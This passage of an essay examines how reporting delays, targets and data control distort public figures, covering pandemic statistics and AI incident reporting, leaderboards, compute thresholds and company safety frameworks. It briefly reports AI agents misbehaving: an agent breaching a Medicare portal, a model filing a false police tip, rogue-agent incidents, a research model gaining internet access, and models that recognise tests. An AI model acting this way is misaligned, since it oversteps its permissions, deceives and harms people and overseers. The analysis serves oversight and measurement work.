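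All of this assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. In the example, hospitals usually report half of all patients in the first week. If they were so busy in week 4 that they reported only 40%, the true total is 200, and the nowcast of 160 is too low.

The basic method is simple, but Johnson and colleagues say that nowcasts are still rare in public health. Most agencies either show the incomplete figures or leave the latest ones off the chart.

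### Eight methods compared in real time

Wolffram and colleagues ran an unusually strict test of nowcasting. Every day from November 22, 2021, to April 29, 2022, they collected nowcasts of the German hospitalisation incidence from six academic groups, the Robert Koch Institute and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Most earlier studies had applied one method to old data, which hides the difficulties of working in real time. Wolffram and colleagues also registered their evaluation criteria at the start so that they could not later choose criteria to suit the results, and they disclosed the few changes they made.

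Each day, the teams estimated the final values for that day and the previous 28, with ranges meant to contain the final value 50% and 95% of the time. Most methods reduced the error in the uncorrected national figures by roughly 80%, and the best reduced it by about 90%. An average of all eight nowcasts did best for the most recent days.

Most teams assumed that almost no reports would arrive after about 40 days, so their estimates were slightly too low. Almost all the ranges were also too narrow, so the final value fell outside them much more often than it should have. The two methods with the most realistic ranges based them on the size of their own past errors. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same data, reports that adjusting each method for its past errors improved almost all of them.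 Giving the better methods more weight in the average helped little.

The Technical University of Ilmenau's method performed best nationally. It allowed for delays of up to 84 days and used case counts to predict how many people would need hospital care. Its lead was partly luck, because it tended to overestimate the hospitalisations that would be added within 84 days, and this error offset the later additions it ignored. When the organisers counted only reports that arrived within 40 days, and shortened the method's maximum delay to match, its lead disappeared. The method also assumed that a constant share of cases would be hospitalised, so it overestimated hospitalisations in January 2022, when the milder Omicron variant took over.

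The other methods failed when reporting patterns suddenly changed. Most produced nowcasts that were too low for Saxony in November 2021, and the organisers put a warning on their website because they knew about the crisis in the hospitals. In Bremen, nowcasts were too high in early January 2022, just before officials removed entries that were probably mistaken. Nowcasts for the whole country were too low after the Easter weekend, when fewer reports than usual had come in.

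Even the "final" values depended on the cutoff date the organisers chose. They used the figures available on August 8, 2022, so late reports had 259 days to arrive for the first day of the study but only 100 for the last. Whether very late additions belong in the count is also debatable. In Bavaria, about 21% of infected hospital patients were there mainly for another reason, and this is probably more common among people admitted long after their positive test.

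### England's lost cases

A nowcast cannot correct for a kind of failure that doesn't appear in its past data. In 2020, Public Health England used software that copied laboratory results into an old Excel file format that held only about 65,000 rows. The software dropped whatever didn't fit. This left 15,841 positive results out of the daily figures between September 25 and October 2.

The number of lost cases grew from 957 on September 25 to 4,786 on October 2, which hid the trend. The UK's published count only rose from 6,874 to 6,968 between those dates, so the epidemic seemed stable. With the lost cases included, the count rose by 50%, from 7,831 to 11,754. Officials then added the backlog to the figures for October 3 and 4, and the count for October 4 reached 22,961.

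The people affected had received their results, but their names had not reached contact tracers. *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021) used the accident as a natural experiment, since some areas, apparently by chance, lost a much larger share of their cases than others. It estimated that cases traced on time led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks than those the system had missed. An earlier version of the paper linked the failure to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths. These totals rest on the assumption that the areas would otherwise have followed similar paths, but they suggest that a week's delay in passing on data led to many deaths.

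### How long AI incidents take to surface

Authorities can take months to learn of AI incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

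In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). As with the German hospital figures, there were two delays. A legal deadline can speed up only the reporting of incidents a company has already detected, but the company can detect them sooner by monitoring its models more closely.

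Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. A chart of these cases by the month they happened would fall after June. OpenAI may have made its agents safer over the summer, or it may not yet have found or published the later cases. The German hospitalisation chart also fell at the end, even while hospitalisations were rising.

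News-based records can be slower still. In the 75 self-driving-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. A few very long delays account for much of this average. The curve the team fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, but it also implies that about one report in eight takes more than a year. Its mean is almost 500 days, nearly three times the observed mean, so the data are a poor guide to how long the longest delays are.

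For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was only one day. Applying the same delay correction to a whole incident database would therefore add far too many recent deepfake incidents or far too few recent car incidents.

### What AI incident reports lack

To build a reporting triangle, an analyst needs to know when each event happened. Abraham and colleagues point out that AI incidents are typically recorded by report date instead. Some harms have no clear date, for example when a chatbot gives a user bad advice over several months.

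The analyst also needs to know when each report arrived. The Robert Koch Institute archived every daily version of its hospital data, so anyone could see what was known on a given day. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a public record of when the company noticed it, told the authorities and published the case. The gap between the first two dates would show how promptly the company reports what it finds.

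The hardest requirement to meet is a stable pattern of delays. Suppose a company has published two incidents from the latest quarter, and in the past it published 25% of its incidents that quickly. A nowcast would estimate a total of eight. But if the company has just begun to publish everything promptly, the true number may be two. Companies largely decide when to disclose incidents, and they may release several at once, so past delays predict future ones poorly. Abraham and colleagues call for models that let delays change over time, for instance after a new regulation. Such models would need far more data than 19 cases or 75 incidents.

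Small counts also make it harder to correct for reporting delays. Most months in the self-driving-car records had no incidents, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Johnson and colleagues adjust their method to handle zeros, but no adjustment can reveal much about a month for which no reports have arrived.

Reporting deadlines would help more with delays than better statistics would. California requires collisions to be reported within ten days, so an analyst knows when the count should be complete. Abraham and colleagues suggest limits from 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents to 15 days for the mildest. If companies complied, the count of detected incidents would need little correction after two weeks.

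### Internal models and public scores

Capability scores are also delayed, although the comparison with late hospital reports is an inference. Charts of AI progress usually show models by release date, but developers use the models internally first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that one of the company's internal models disproved a famous conjecture in geometry that month. A chart limited to released models would not have included this result.

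A model can do harm before its release date, because internal models can also cause incidents. OpenAI, for example, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The gap matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, the internal model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long. A constant gap would not affect the measured growth rate. But if the gap widened from three months to six over a year, the public chart would show only nine months of progress in that year. The doubling time would appear to be 4.8 months, even though progress inside the company had not slowed.

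## Numbers used as targets and triggers

Delays made Germany's hospitalisation thresholds unreliable, even without anybody trying to influence the figures. But the people who produce a number have a reason to influence it when it is used to judge whether a minister has kept a promise or whether a region must close its restaurants. A target is a number that somebody has promised to reach, and a trigger is a number at which a rule takes effect. People are usually tempted to push a number up to meet a target, and often tempted to hold it down to avoid a trigger.

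The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, while writing about monetary policy. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) gives the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original, narrower point was that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, because people change their behaviour in response.

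People can respond to a target by changing the activity, changing the count or falsifying the record. In a simplified form,

published figure = real activity + items added by looser counting + false entries.

A target puts pressure on the total, and the total alone does not show which part of it grew.

### Britain's 100,000 tests

On April 2, 2020, when the UK was doing roughly 10,000 coronavirus tests a day, the government announced a goal of 100,000 a day by the end of the month. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, later announced that the UK had done 122,000 tests on April 30. But HSJ, a trade publication for health service managers, revealed that the government had changed how it counted tests. About 40,000 of the 122,000 were kits that it had posted to people, and nobody knew whether the recipients had used them.

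In terms of the formula, real activity was about 82,000 tests, looser counting added about 40,000, and there is no suggestion of false entries. The government had increased testing about eightfold in four weeks but still missed its target by 18,000. According to HSJ, the daily figure afterwards consistently fell short of 100,000.

As chair of the UK Statistics Authority, the official statistics watchdog, Norgrove (2020) wrote to Hancock on May 11 to ask what the target meant. It could refer to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested, and these numbers can be very different. Suppose laboratories could process 120,000 samples a day, but staff take 90,000 swabs and 80,000 results come back, from 65,000 people. A government that has not chosen one of these measures in advance can announce whichever is highest.

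Something similar happened with the next target, 200,000 tests a day by the end of May. The government declared success because capacity had passed 205,000, although it counted only about 116,000 tests that day. In April, its headline claim had been about tests carried out.

Norgrove wrote again on June 2, much more sharply, complaining that the government seemed to want the largest possible number of tests even if the public understood less as a result. Hancock (2020) replied on June 11 that the programme had grown quickly to meet an urgent need and that its data systems were still being developed. He did not defend the counting method or say which of the four meanings the targets had. But he promised a weekly report on the programme's performance, including how quickly people got their results, and separate estimates of how many people were infected. The total number of tests does not measure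 speed, even though a result that arrives after a week is of little use for stopping transmission.

### Antibody tests in the viral count

In May 2020, Virginia's published testing figures combined viral tests, which look for a current infection, with antibody tests, which look in the blood for signs of a past one. Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, reported that Virginia officials felt pressured by rankings of states by tests per person. Clark Mercer, chief of staff to Governor Ralph Northam, claimed that other states were already combining the two and that Virginia could not win by keeping them separate. "Now we are including them, and our ranking will be better," Mercer said.

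Mixing viral and antibody tests also affected test positivity. People usually take a viral test because they feel ill or have met someone who is. Antibody tests are meant for the general population, so a smaller share of them tends to be positive. In the invented example below, 10,000 people take a viral test and 5,000 take an antibody test, and 200 of the antibody tests are positive.

| What the state publishes | Tests | Positives | Positivity |
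|---|---|---|---|
| Viral tests only | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15.0% |
| All viral and antibody tests | 15,000 | 1,700 | 11.3% |
| Viral tests and negative antibody tests | 14,800 | 1,500 | 10.1% |

The last row matters because some states listed positive antibody tests separately, as probable cases. If a state did this but kept negative antibody tests in its total, its positivity rate would have been even lower.

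Northam had said repeatedly that positivity must fall for 14 days before Virginia could loosen its restrictions. Antibody testing was growing quickly that month. In Colorado, which reported antibody and viral tests separately, antibody tests made up 30% of the tests done in the first half of May. If the share of antibody tests in a combined figure rises every day for two weeks, positivity can fall every day even if the virus is spreading as fast as before. Including antibody tests therefore helped Virginia both to approach a target and to meet the condition for loosening its restrictions.

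Route Fifty at first found no evidence that any other state mixed its results, and showed that the three places Virginia's health department had named did not. But Mercer had been right that Virginia was not alone. A week later, the founders of the COVID Tracking Project reported in Route Fifty's *‘How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?’* that Pennsylvania, Texas, Georgia and the CDC were also mixing theirs. So was Vermont, though its officials said they had not known, and Maine had just stopped.

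As late as May 18, the CDC's website said its figures covered only viral tests. After the agency removed that statement, its total rose by 630,205 tests, of which 52,429 (8.3%) were positive, compared with about 15% of the previous 10.2 million. The figures do not show how much of the difference came from antibody tests, because the share of new viral tests that came back positive was also falling.

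Virginia separated its figures, and Northam apologised. The CDC and Vermont also mixed their counts, with no known ranking to protect, so a mixed count does not prove intent to mislead. Mercer was unusual in stating the incentive openly. His explanation also shows how rankings can spread a bad practice, since a state that believes its rivals have loosened their counting looks worse if it keeps to the stricter rule.

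### The Sicilian figures

From November 2020, Italy placed each region in a coloured tier based on data the region itself sent to the national health institute. A region in the red tier had to close its bars, restaurants and most shops. In March 2021, police put three people who worked for Sicily's regional government under house arrest on suspicion of altering the daily numbers of tests, cases and deaths. A Reuters report carried by BreakingNews.ie (2021) cited about 40 alleged forgeries.

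Investigators had recorded a telephone call in which the region's health chief, Ruggero Razza, allegedly told an official to spread some deaths out a bit. Moving deaths or cases between dates is hard to notice because the total stays the same. For example, a region might have 600, 900 and 600 cases in three successive weeks, with stricter rules beginning at 800 a week. If officials move 150 cases from the second week to the third, the figures become 600, 750 and 750, and the region never reaches the trigger.

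Razza resigned but denied wrongdoing. He said that Sicily had no need to hide infections because it had often acted before Rome and imposed stricter measures (Prentis, *Sicily health chief resigns over claims he faked Covid statistics*). Police said at the time that they had no serious evidence against him.

The alleged motive later looked weaker, at least for the death figures. According to BlogSicilia's *La dirigente indagata torna al suo posto e anche col massimo dell'indennità* (2022), prosecutors in Palermo concluded that the number of deaths played no part in deciding a region's tier. Maria Letizia Di Liberti, the senior official among those arrested, told them that her department had suggested placing Sicily among the regions at risk because the trend was worrying. Razza had returned to office in June 2021. By April 2022 a court had lifted Di Liberti's suspension and the region had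 given her another department to run, although she was still under investigation. More than a year after the arrests, there was still no verdict on the alleged forgeries.

If the allegation is true, better definitions would not have helped, because the officials knew the rules and entered false numbers. To catch false entries, someone must be able to compare the published figures with hospital and laboratory records. In Britain and Virginia, a clear written definition of a test would have been enough to expose the problem.

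### Chatbot Arena

Gasser and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to AI, but the comparison with these three pandemic cases is an inference. The best-documented AI example is Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers cite their models' rank on the resulting leaderboard in product announcements, so the rank works as a target.

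In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined public records with contests they collected themselves, in which they asked each unnamed model who had made it. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models were on the leaderboard.

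"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. A 17-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning about 52% of contests, but several other models ranked between the two copies.

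Choosing the best of many noisy scores raises the result even when no version is better than another. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores for equally good models will be about 20 points too high on average. The developer can get this increase without any false votes by choosing which score to count, much as a government could choose the most flattering of Norgrove's four meanings.

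Access to data was also unequal. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (those whose trained weights anyone can download) combined. Such data can help a developer train for what Arena users like. When the team trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training changed the model itself, but only narrowly, since its score on a general knowledge test did not improve.

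The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing had been public for a year and that any developer could test privately. They argued that developers who test more versions are not treating others unfairly, and that publishing scores for unreleased models would make little sense because the public could not try them. They also objected that the large gain from Arena data was measured on Arena-Hard, not by votes on the site.

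Some of this is persuasive. If the 27 versions really differed in quality, choosing the best would give users a better model as well as raise the score. Votes cast after release also gradually remove the part of a score that is due to luck, provided the released model is the one that was tested. But the version of Llama 4 whose high rank Meta had advertised was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the different version that the public could download later ranked 32nd. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. A public list of every version tested would solve most of the remaining problem, because readers could allow for the number of attempts.

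### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers have used the amount of computation used to train a model as a trigger for legal duties because it is easier to define than danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

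A standard approximation for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the "words" are strictly tokens, which are often fragments of words. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the EU threshold. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10²³ to improve the model's reasoning, the total passes 10²⁵. The rules on what counts therefore matter as much as the number. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Commission's guidelines also include the computation used to generate artificial training data.

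A developer could stay below a training computation threshold in several ways. It could train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when answering, since that computation takes place after training. It could train the small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), and California's definition does not mention the computation used to train the larger model. It could also treat two stages of work as two separate models, or report a false figure. Outsiders would struggle to detect a false figure because most leading developers no longer publish their training computation, and independent estimates have wide margins of error.

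There is no public evidence that any developer has limited a training run to avoid these laws. Economists usually look for such avoidance by checking whether cases bunch just below a threshold. In France, for example, unusually many firms have 49 employees because several legal duties begin at 50. Too few AI developers disclose their training computation for this test to be reliable. The available evidence suggests that developers are not avoiding the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, and staying below it would put a company at a serious disadvantage in competing to have the best model.

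Some strong models are below the EU threshold for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Its developer had limited access to advanced chips and therefore a strong reason to train efficiently. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than the earlier GPT-4.5, because improving a model after its main training run had become a better use of resources.

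A measure can drift without anyone gaming it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with just under a fixed threshold of computation would perform like one trained two years earlier with eight times as much. The EU AI Act allows for this to some extent, since the Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it. The Commission can also accept evidence that a model above the threshold is not especially risky.

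### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Companies' own safety frameworks use more relevant triggers. These published policies describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what protections it will add if a model has them. The company writes the threshold, usually runs the test, and faces expensive safeguards or a delayed release if a model crosses it. Sicily's government had similar incentives when it supplied the data that decided its own restrictions. The comparison does not imply that any AI company has forged a result.

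A company could be late to report that its models have crossed a threshold even if its staff believe every number they report. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a test of biological knowledge and the best models gain three points a month. If a hurried test with poor elicitation gives scores six points too low, the company will record the crossing two months late.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

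Vague triggers were one of the main weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no method for measuring severity. For major decisions, including whether to pause development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Under several frameworks, companies judged risk relative to what competitors had already released. This resembles the problem Mercer described with state rankings, because each company can justify relaxing its standard by pointing to another that has done so.

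Few frameworks gave an independent person the power to object. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Some frameworks had also become weaker over time. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Revised COVID-19 case definitions posed the same problem.

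The scores need some caution because they measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a thorough document would outscore a careful one with a short document. The criteria also came largely from earlier work by the team's own non-profit, SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Companies sometimes act on their own triggers despite the incentive to stay below a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and similar weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies could still release their products, so neither case shows what a company would do if crossing a threshold meant a long pause.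 Eight days before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard for that level of protection so that it no longer covered some threats from sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows that a company can rewrite a requirement shortly before having to meet it.

Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines could worsen the problem described by Goodhart's law by encouraging vague commitments, since a promise to pause at a precise score is easier to break than a promise to consider appropriate measures. The EU's code of practice is less exposed to this problem because signatories must supply frameworks that meet specified criteria.

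### Planning for measures to decay

Gasser and colleagues think better tests will not solve the problem, because any test that matters will lose its meaning as developers adapt to it. They want regulators to check their own measures as carefully as they check AI systems, and they propose three principles.

The first is that a regulator should keep asking whether its categories still make sense. If a platform's AI is judged by how long users stay, it may learn to show them divisive posts. A review by engineers, outside researchers and users could ask who is being harmed, while an engagement target would only track whether the number had risen. The second is to use several measures that limit one another, because a gain in ability can hide a loss of safety in a combined score. A hiring system, for example, could have separate scores for accuracy, equal selection rates across groups and stability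 over time.

The third principle is to learn from how measures fail. Gasser and colleagues list signs that a measure is failing: scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, test results that improve while real-world outcomes do not, and test answers that leak into training data. Each major test would have a sunset clause and expire unless someone showed again that it measured what it should. Independent reviewers and several evaluators with different interests would check this.

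OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark. A sunset clause could have required a review after one year, six months sooner. That review would not have depended on a developer deciding to investigate a test that compared it with its rivals.

The signs of decay are harder to interpret than the proposal suggests. Scores can also approach the maximum because models have really improved, as happened on METR's first suite of tasks, and leading models can be hard to tell apart because they are equally good. A gap between test results and real outcomes is much better evidence of decay, but finding one requires reliable data on outcomes. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release was still underdeveloped. A regulator would therefore have little outcome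 data to check its tests against.

The essay also overstates how directly models adapt when it describes them as learning from an evaluation while it is going on, with no human in between. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, but running a test does not normally change the model. Scores affect later models when developers train on similar tasks or choose versions that do well. Because people make those decisions, rules can influence them more than the essay implies. For example, developers can keep some tests away from the teams that train models, and auditors can check that they have.

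Using several measures creates a risk that a developer will advertise whichever looks best. In Britain, a COVID-19 "test" could mean four different things, which made testing targets easier to meet. Using several measures works only if the regulator says in advance which ones it will publish and then publishes all of them.

### When a target produces real effort

One argument for targets is that Britain's testing expanded greatly in April 2020, even excluding the posted kits. A public deadline probably helped the government hire staff, open laboratories and settle disputes quickly. No one can say how much of the growth would have happened anyway, since every rich country was trying to expand testing that spring, but the deadline surely had effects beyond the 40,000 kits.

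Benchmarks have had similar benefits. Developers who competed on programming tests produced models that program much better, and private testing on Chatbot Arena probably made some models more pleasant to use. A safety target could work the same way. If a law required models to resist 99% of a set of attempts to extract weapons instructions, developers would work harder to make models resist them, and some of that work would protect against attempts outside the set.

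A target tends to produce useful effort as long as doing the real job is the easiest way to raise the number. In early April, the British government could add tens of thousands of tests by opening laboratories. By the last days of the month, it was too late to open more, but the government could still mail 40,000 kits and count them as tests. Looser counting is most tempting when the deadline is close and the remaining gap is small. A developer in that position might test a 27th version of a model or reconsider the wording of a threshold.

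Even an honest effort to hit a target can make the number less useful for other purposes. As Britain expanded testing, it found a larger share of infections, so its case count became a worse guide to the epidemic even as the testing programme improved. Hancock's reply to the Statistics Authority offered a sensible solution, with one set of figures to judge the testing programme and separate estimates of the virus's spread. An AI regulator could do the same by letting developers train against one published set of safety tests while outside evaluators measure the danger with another set that developers never see.

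## Political and commercial control of the figures

Publishing separate figures for separate purposes helps only if someone other than the institution being judged controls at least one set. During the pandemic, governments collected and published most of the numbers voters used to judge them. A government in that position can make its record look better without falsifying anything, by deciding which deaths belong in a total, moving data collection to a different office, or stopping publication.

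### New York's nursing-home deaths

On March 25, 2020, New York's health department told nursing homes that they could not refuse patients solely because they had COVID-19. Hospitals needed the beds, but critics said the order would bring the virus to the people most likely to die of it. The number of nursing home residents who died therefore became a test of Governor Andrew Cuomo's policy, and his own administration published that number.

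New York's health department included residents in its nursing-home death figure only if they died inside a home. If they died in hospital, it counted them only in the state's overall total. Letitia James, the state's elected attorney general, asked 62 homes, about a tenth of those in the state, for deaths in both places. Her report of January 28, 2021, gave 1,914 deaths among their residents, while the department had recorded 1,229. She concluded that the department might have undercounted by as much as 50%. The counting rule did not explain the whole gap. One home told investigators of 40 deaths, 27 of them on the premises, but the department's figures showed 11.

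The department released its statewide count of hospital deaths the same day. Including those deaths, at least 12,743 long-term care residents had died by January 19, compared with 8,505 in the published figures. Howard Zucker, the health commissioner, objected to the word "undercount" because the state's overall death toll had not changed. That was true, but the dispute was about nursing homes, and the published number of deaths among their residents had been far too low.

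Two weeks later, Cuomo's senior aide Melissa DeRosa told state lawmakers that the administration had withheld the figures from them because it feared how federal investigators would use the data. Investigators for the State Assembly reported in November 2021 that the governor's office had substantially revised a health department report on nursing-home deaths, largely to counter criticism of the March order. In 2022 the state comptroller's auditors found that the department had left about 4,100 deaths out of its public count. As in Turkey, officials had the fuller count and chose to publish the smaller one. Manhattan prosecutors closed their own inquiry without bringing charges.

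### Moving hospital data away from the CDC

The evidence of political control is weaker for the transfer of American hospital data in July 2020, although the transfer at first looked like a more serious case. The Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, told hospitals to stop sending their daily figures to the CDC from July 15. They were to report instead to the department's new system, either through their state or through a contractor, TeleTracking.

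Officials argued that the CDC's system was slow and hard to change, and that they needed complete daily figures to distribute scarce drugs such as remdesivir. Critics feared that political appointees would now decide what the public saw. The CDC's public page on hospital capacity then disappeared, but after protests officials restored it within days.

The switch immediately disrupted reporting. Hospitals had less than a week to change systems while cases were surging, and Missouri and several other states temporarily lost their own hospital figures. Volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project, still collecting numbers from the states, saw that the federal series was erratic that summer, but by the end of the year they found that it agreed well with the state data. In December 2020 the department began publishing figures for individual hospitals, which was more than the CDC had ever given the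 public.

No evidence has emerged that officials falsified the hospital counts. In January 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that an expert committee review how the government collected and reported key health data. Such a review before the switch could have tested the department's reasons for switching and given hospitals more time. Hospital reporting went back to the CDC in December 2022.

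### China's missing deaths

China dropped most of its strict controls on December 7, 2022, and infections rose rapidly. A week later the National Health Commission stopped reporting infections without symptoms, saying it could no longer count them accurately. This was probably true, since compulsory mass testing had ended. On December 25 the commission stopped publishing daily figures and handed the task to China's disease control centre, which soon stopped daily reports too.

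In the meantime, Chinese officials had explained that they counted a death as a COVID-19 death only if the virus had caused pneumonia or respiratory failure. The WHO's definition was much broader, covering a death from "a clinically compatible illness" in a probable or confirmed case, unless there was a clear alternative cause such as an injury (quoted in Brown, 2022, *Biases in COVID-19 Case and Death Definitions*). If an infection brought on a fatal heart attack in a woman with heart disease, her death could count under the WHO's rule but not under China's. In early January the WHO's head of emergencies, Michael Ryan, called the Chinese definition too narrow and said the published numbers understated the true impact.

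On January 14, 2023, the commission announced 59,938 COVID-related deaths in hospitals between December 8 and January 12. Respiratory failure caused by the virus accounted for 5,503 of these, and other illnesses combined with COVID-19 accounted for the remaining 54,435.

The narrow definition therefore left out about ten of every eleven of these deaths, but that does not explain the earlier figures. On January 8, China's official death toll for the whole pandemic was 5,272. More people than that died of respiratory failure in five weeks of that winter, and their deaths met the narrow definition. Either hospitals had not reported them or officials had not published them. The new total released in January was also incomplete, because it excluded everyone who died at home. The WHO welcomed it and asked for a breakdown by province.

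A low official count alone does not prove concealment. Brown notes that China reported only six COVID-19 deaths between April 17, 2020, and April 16, 2022, and attributes the country's low figures largely to narrow definitions. But lockdowns and mass testing also kept infections rare for most of those two years. Checking either explanation requires a measure such as excess mortality, which does not depend on the official cause of death.

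### The Florida dashboard dispute

In May 2020, Florida's health department dismissed Rebekah Jones, who had managed its COVID-19 dashboard. She said her superiors had told her to manipulate data to support the state's reopening. The governor's office said the department had dismissed her for insubordination. Her account spread widely, and she set up her own dashboard.

The department's inspector general granted her whistleblower protection a year later, which meant only that her complaint qualified for investigation. The results became public in May 2022. Investigators found insufficient evidence that officials had asked her to falsify figures. Officials had temporarily restricted public access to some of the underlying data, but the inspector general cleared them of wrongdoing in doing so.

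Part of the reasoning was that the department also published a detailed daily report. If someone had falsified the dashboard, its numbers would not have matched the report, and epidemiologists, journalists and researchers could have noticed. This is a good argument that nobody tampered with the dashboard alone, but comparing the two could not reveal a case missing from the database used for both. Some caution is also warranted because the inspector general's office was part of the department under investigation.

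The clearer loss of information in Florida came later, in 2021, when the state openly moved from daily to weekly reports and dropped detailed figures on children in hospital. *What Happens When the World's Most Popular COVID-19 Dashboard Can't Get Data?* (Barone, 2021) reports that a state representative and several news organisations sued to get those figures back. The department settled in October 2023 and agreed to publish more detailed data.

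### When the states stopped reporting

Other states also limited what they published. By the first week of June 2021, 24 states were publishing cases and deaths less than seven times a week. In late September, 36 were, including seven that reported three times a week or less, although the Delta variant was killing thousands of Americans every day. Georgia stopped publishing data on prisons and long-term care homes. Nebraska removed its county figures because the emergency order suspending a strict privacy law had expired.

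The Johns Hopkins dashboard relied on these figures. Its programs still ran but had less to collect. Lauren Gardner told Barone that it was disheartening to see states build a system and then not keep it going. Federal agencies still published some of the lost data, but later and in less convenient places.

The delay in weekly reporting matters most when an epidemic is growing. If infections double every ten days, a figure that is seven days old is almost 40% too low. Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data on March 10, 2023, partly because so many states had cut back their reporting.

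Officials can cut back reporting without any motive to conceal the figures. Daily reporting is expensive, health departments were short of staff, and the emergency laws had ended. The effect on an outside reader is much the same as if officials had hidden the data, but the cuts attract less attention because no single one is a scandal.

### What protected the figures

The UK Statistics Authority criticised ministers' testing claims in public letters. It could not force a minister to publish anything, but ministers could not easily ignore its letters because it was an official body whose job was to judge statistics. New York had no equivalent for its health data, so people there had to rely on slower legal powers. Letitia James, the state attorney general, could demand figures from nursing homes, and in February 2021 a state judge ruled that the health department had broken the freedom of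 information law by delaying a request from the Empire Center, a think tank.

Independent compilers were quicker. Outsiders could compare the COVID Tracking Project's state totals with data from the new federal hospital system, which showed first that the system was unreliable and later that it had improved. However, compilers can't detect errors in a source they all share. Johns Hopkins, the CDC and the COVID Tracking Project all depended on the states, so none of them could have used New York's nursing-home figures to discover the hospital deaths those figures left out.

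Letting anyone copy the data protects an honest publisher as well as the public. In February 2020 the Johns Hopkins site crashed under heavy traffic, and Ken Cuccinelli, a senior Department of Homeland Security official, wrongly suggested on Twitter that the university had deliberately stopped sharing its data. Johns Hopkins kept its daily files in a public archive, so anyone could download them and see what had changed between versions.

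### AI's share of AI research

We infer that companies have even more control over some AI figures than these governments had over theirs. A county official or a hospital could contradict a state's count, but almost nobody outside an AI company sees how much of its research is done by AI. That share matters because progress could accelerate sharply if AI speeds up the development of better AI.

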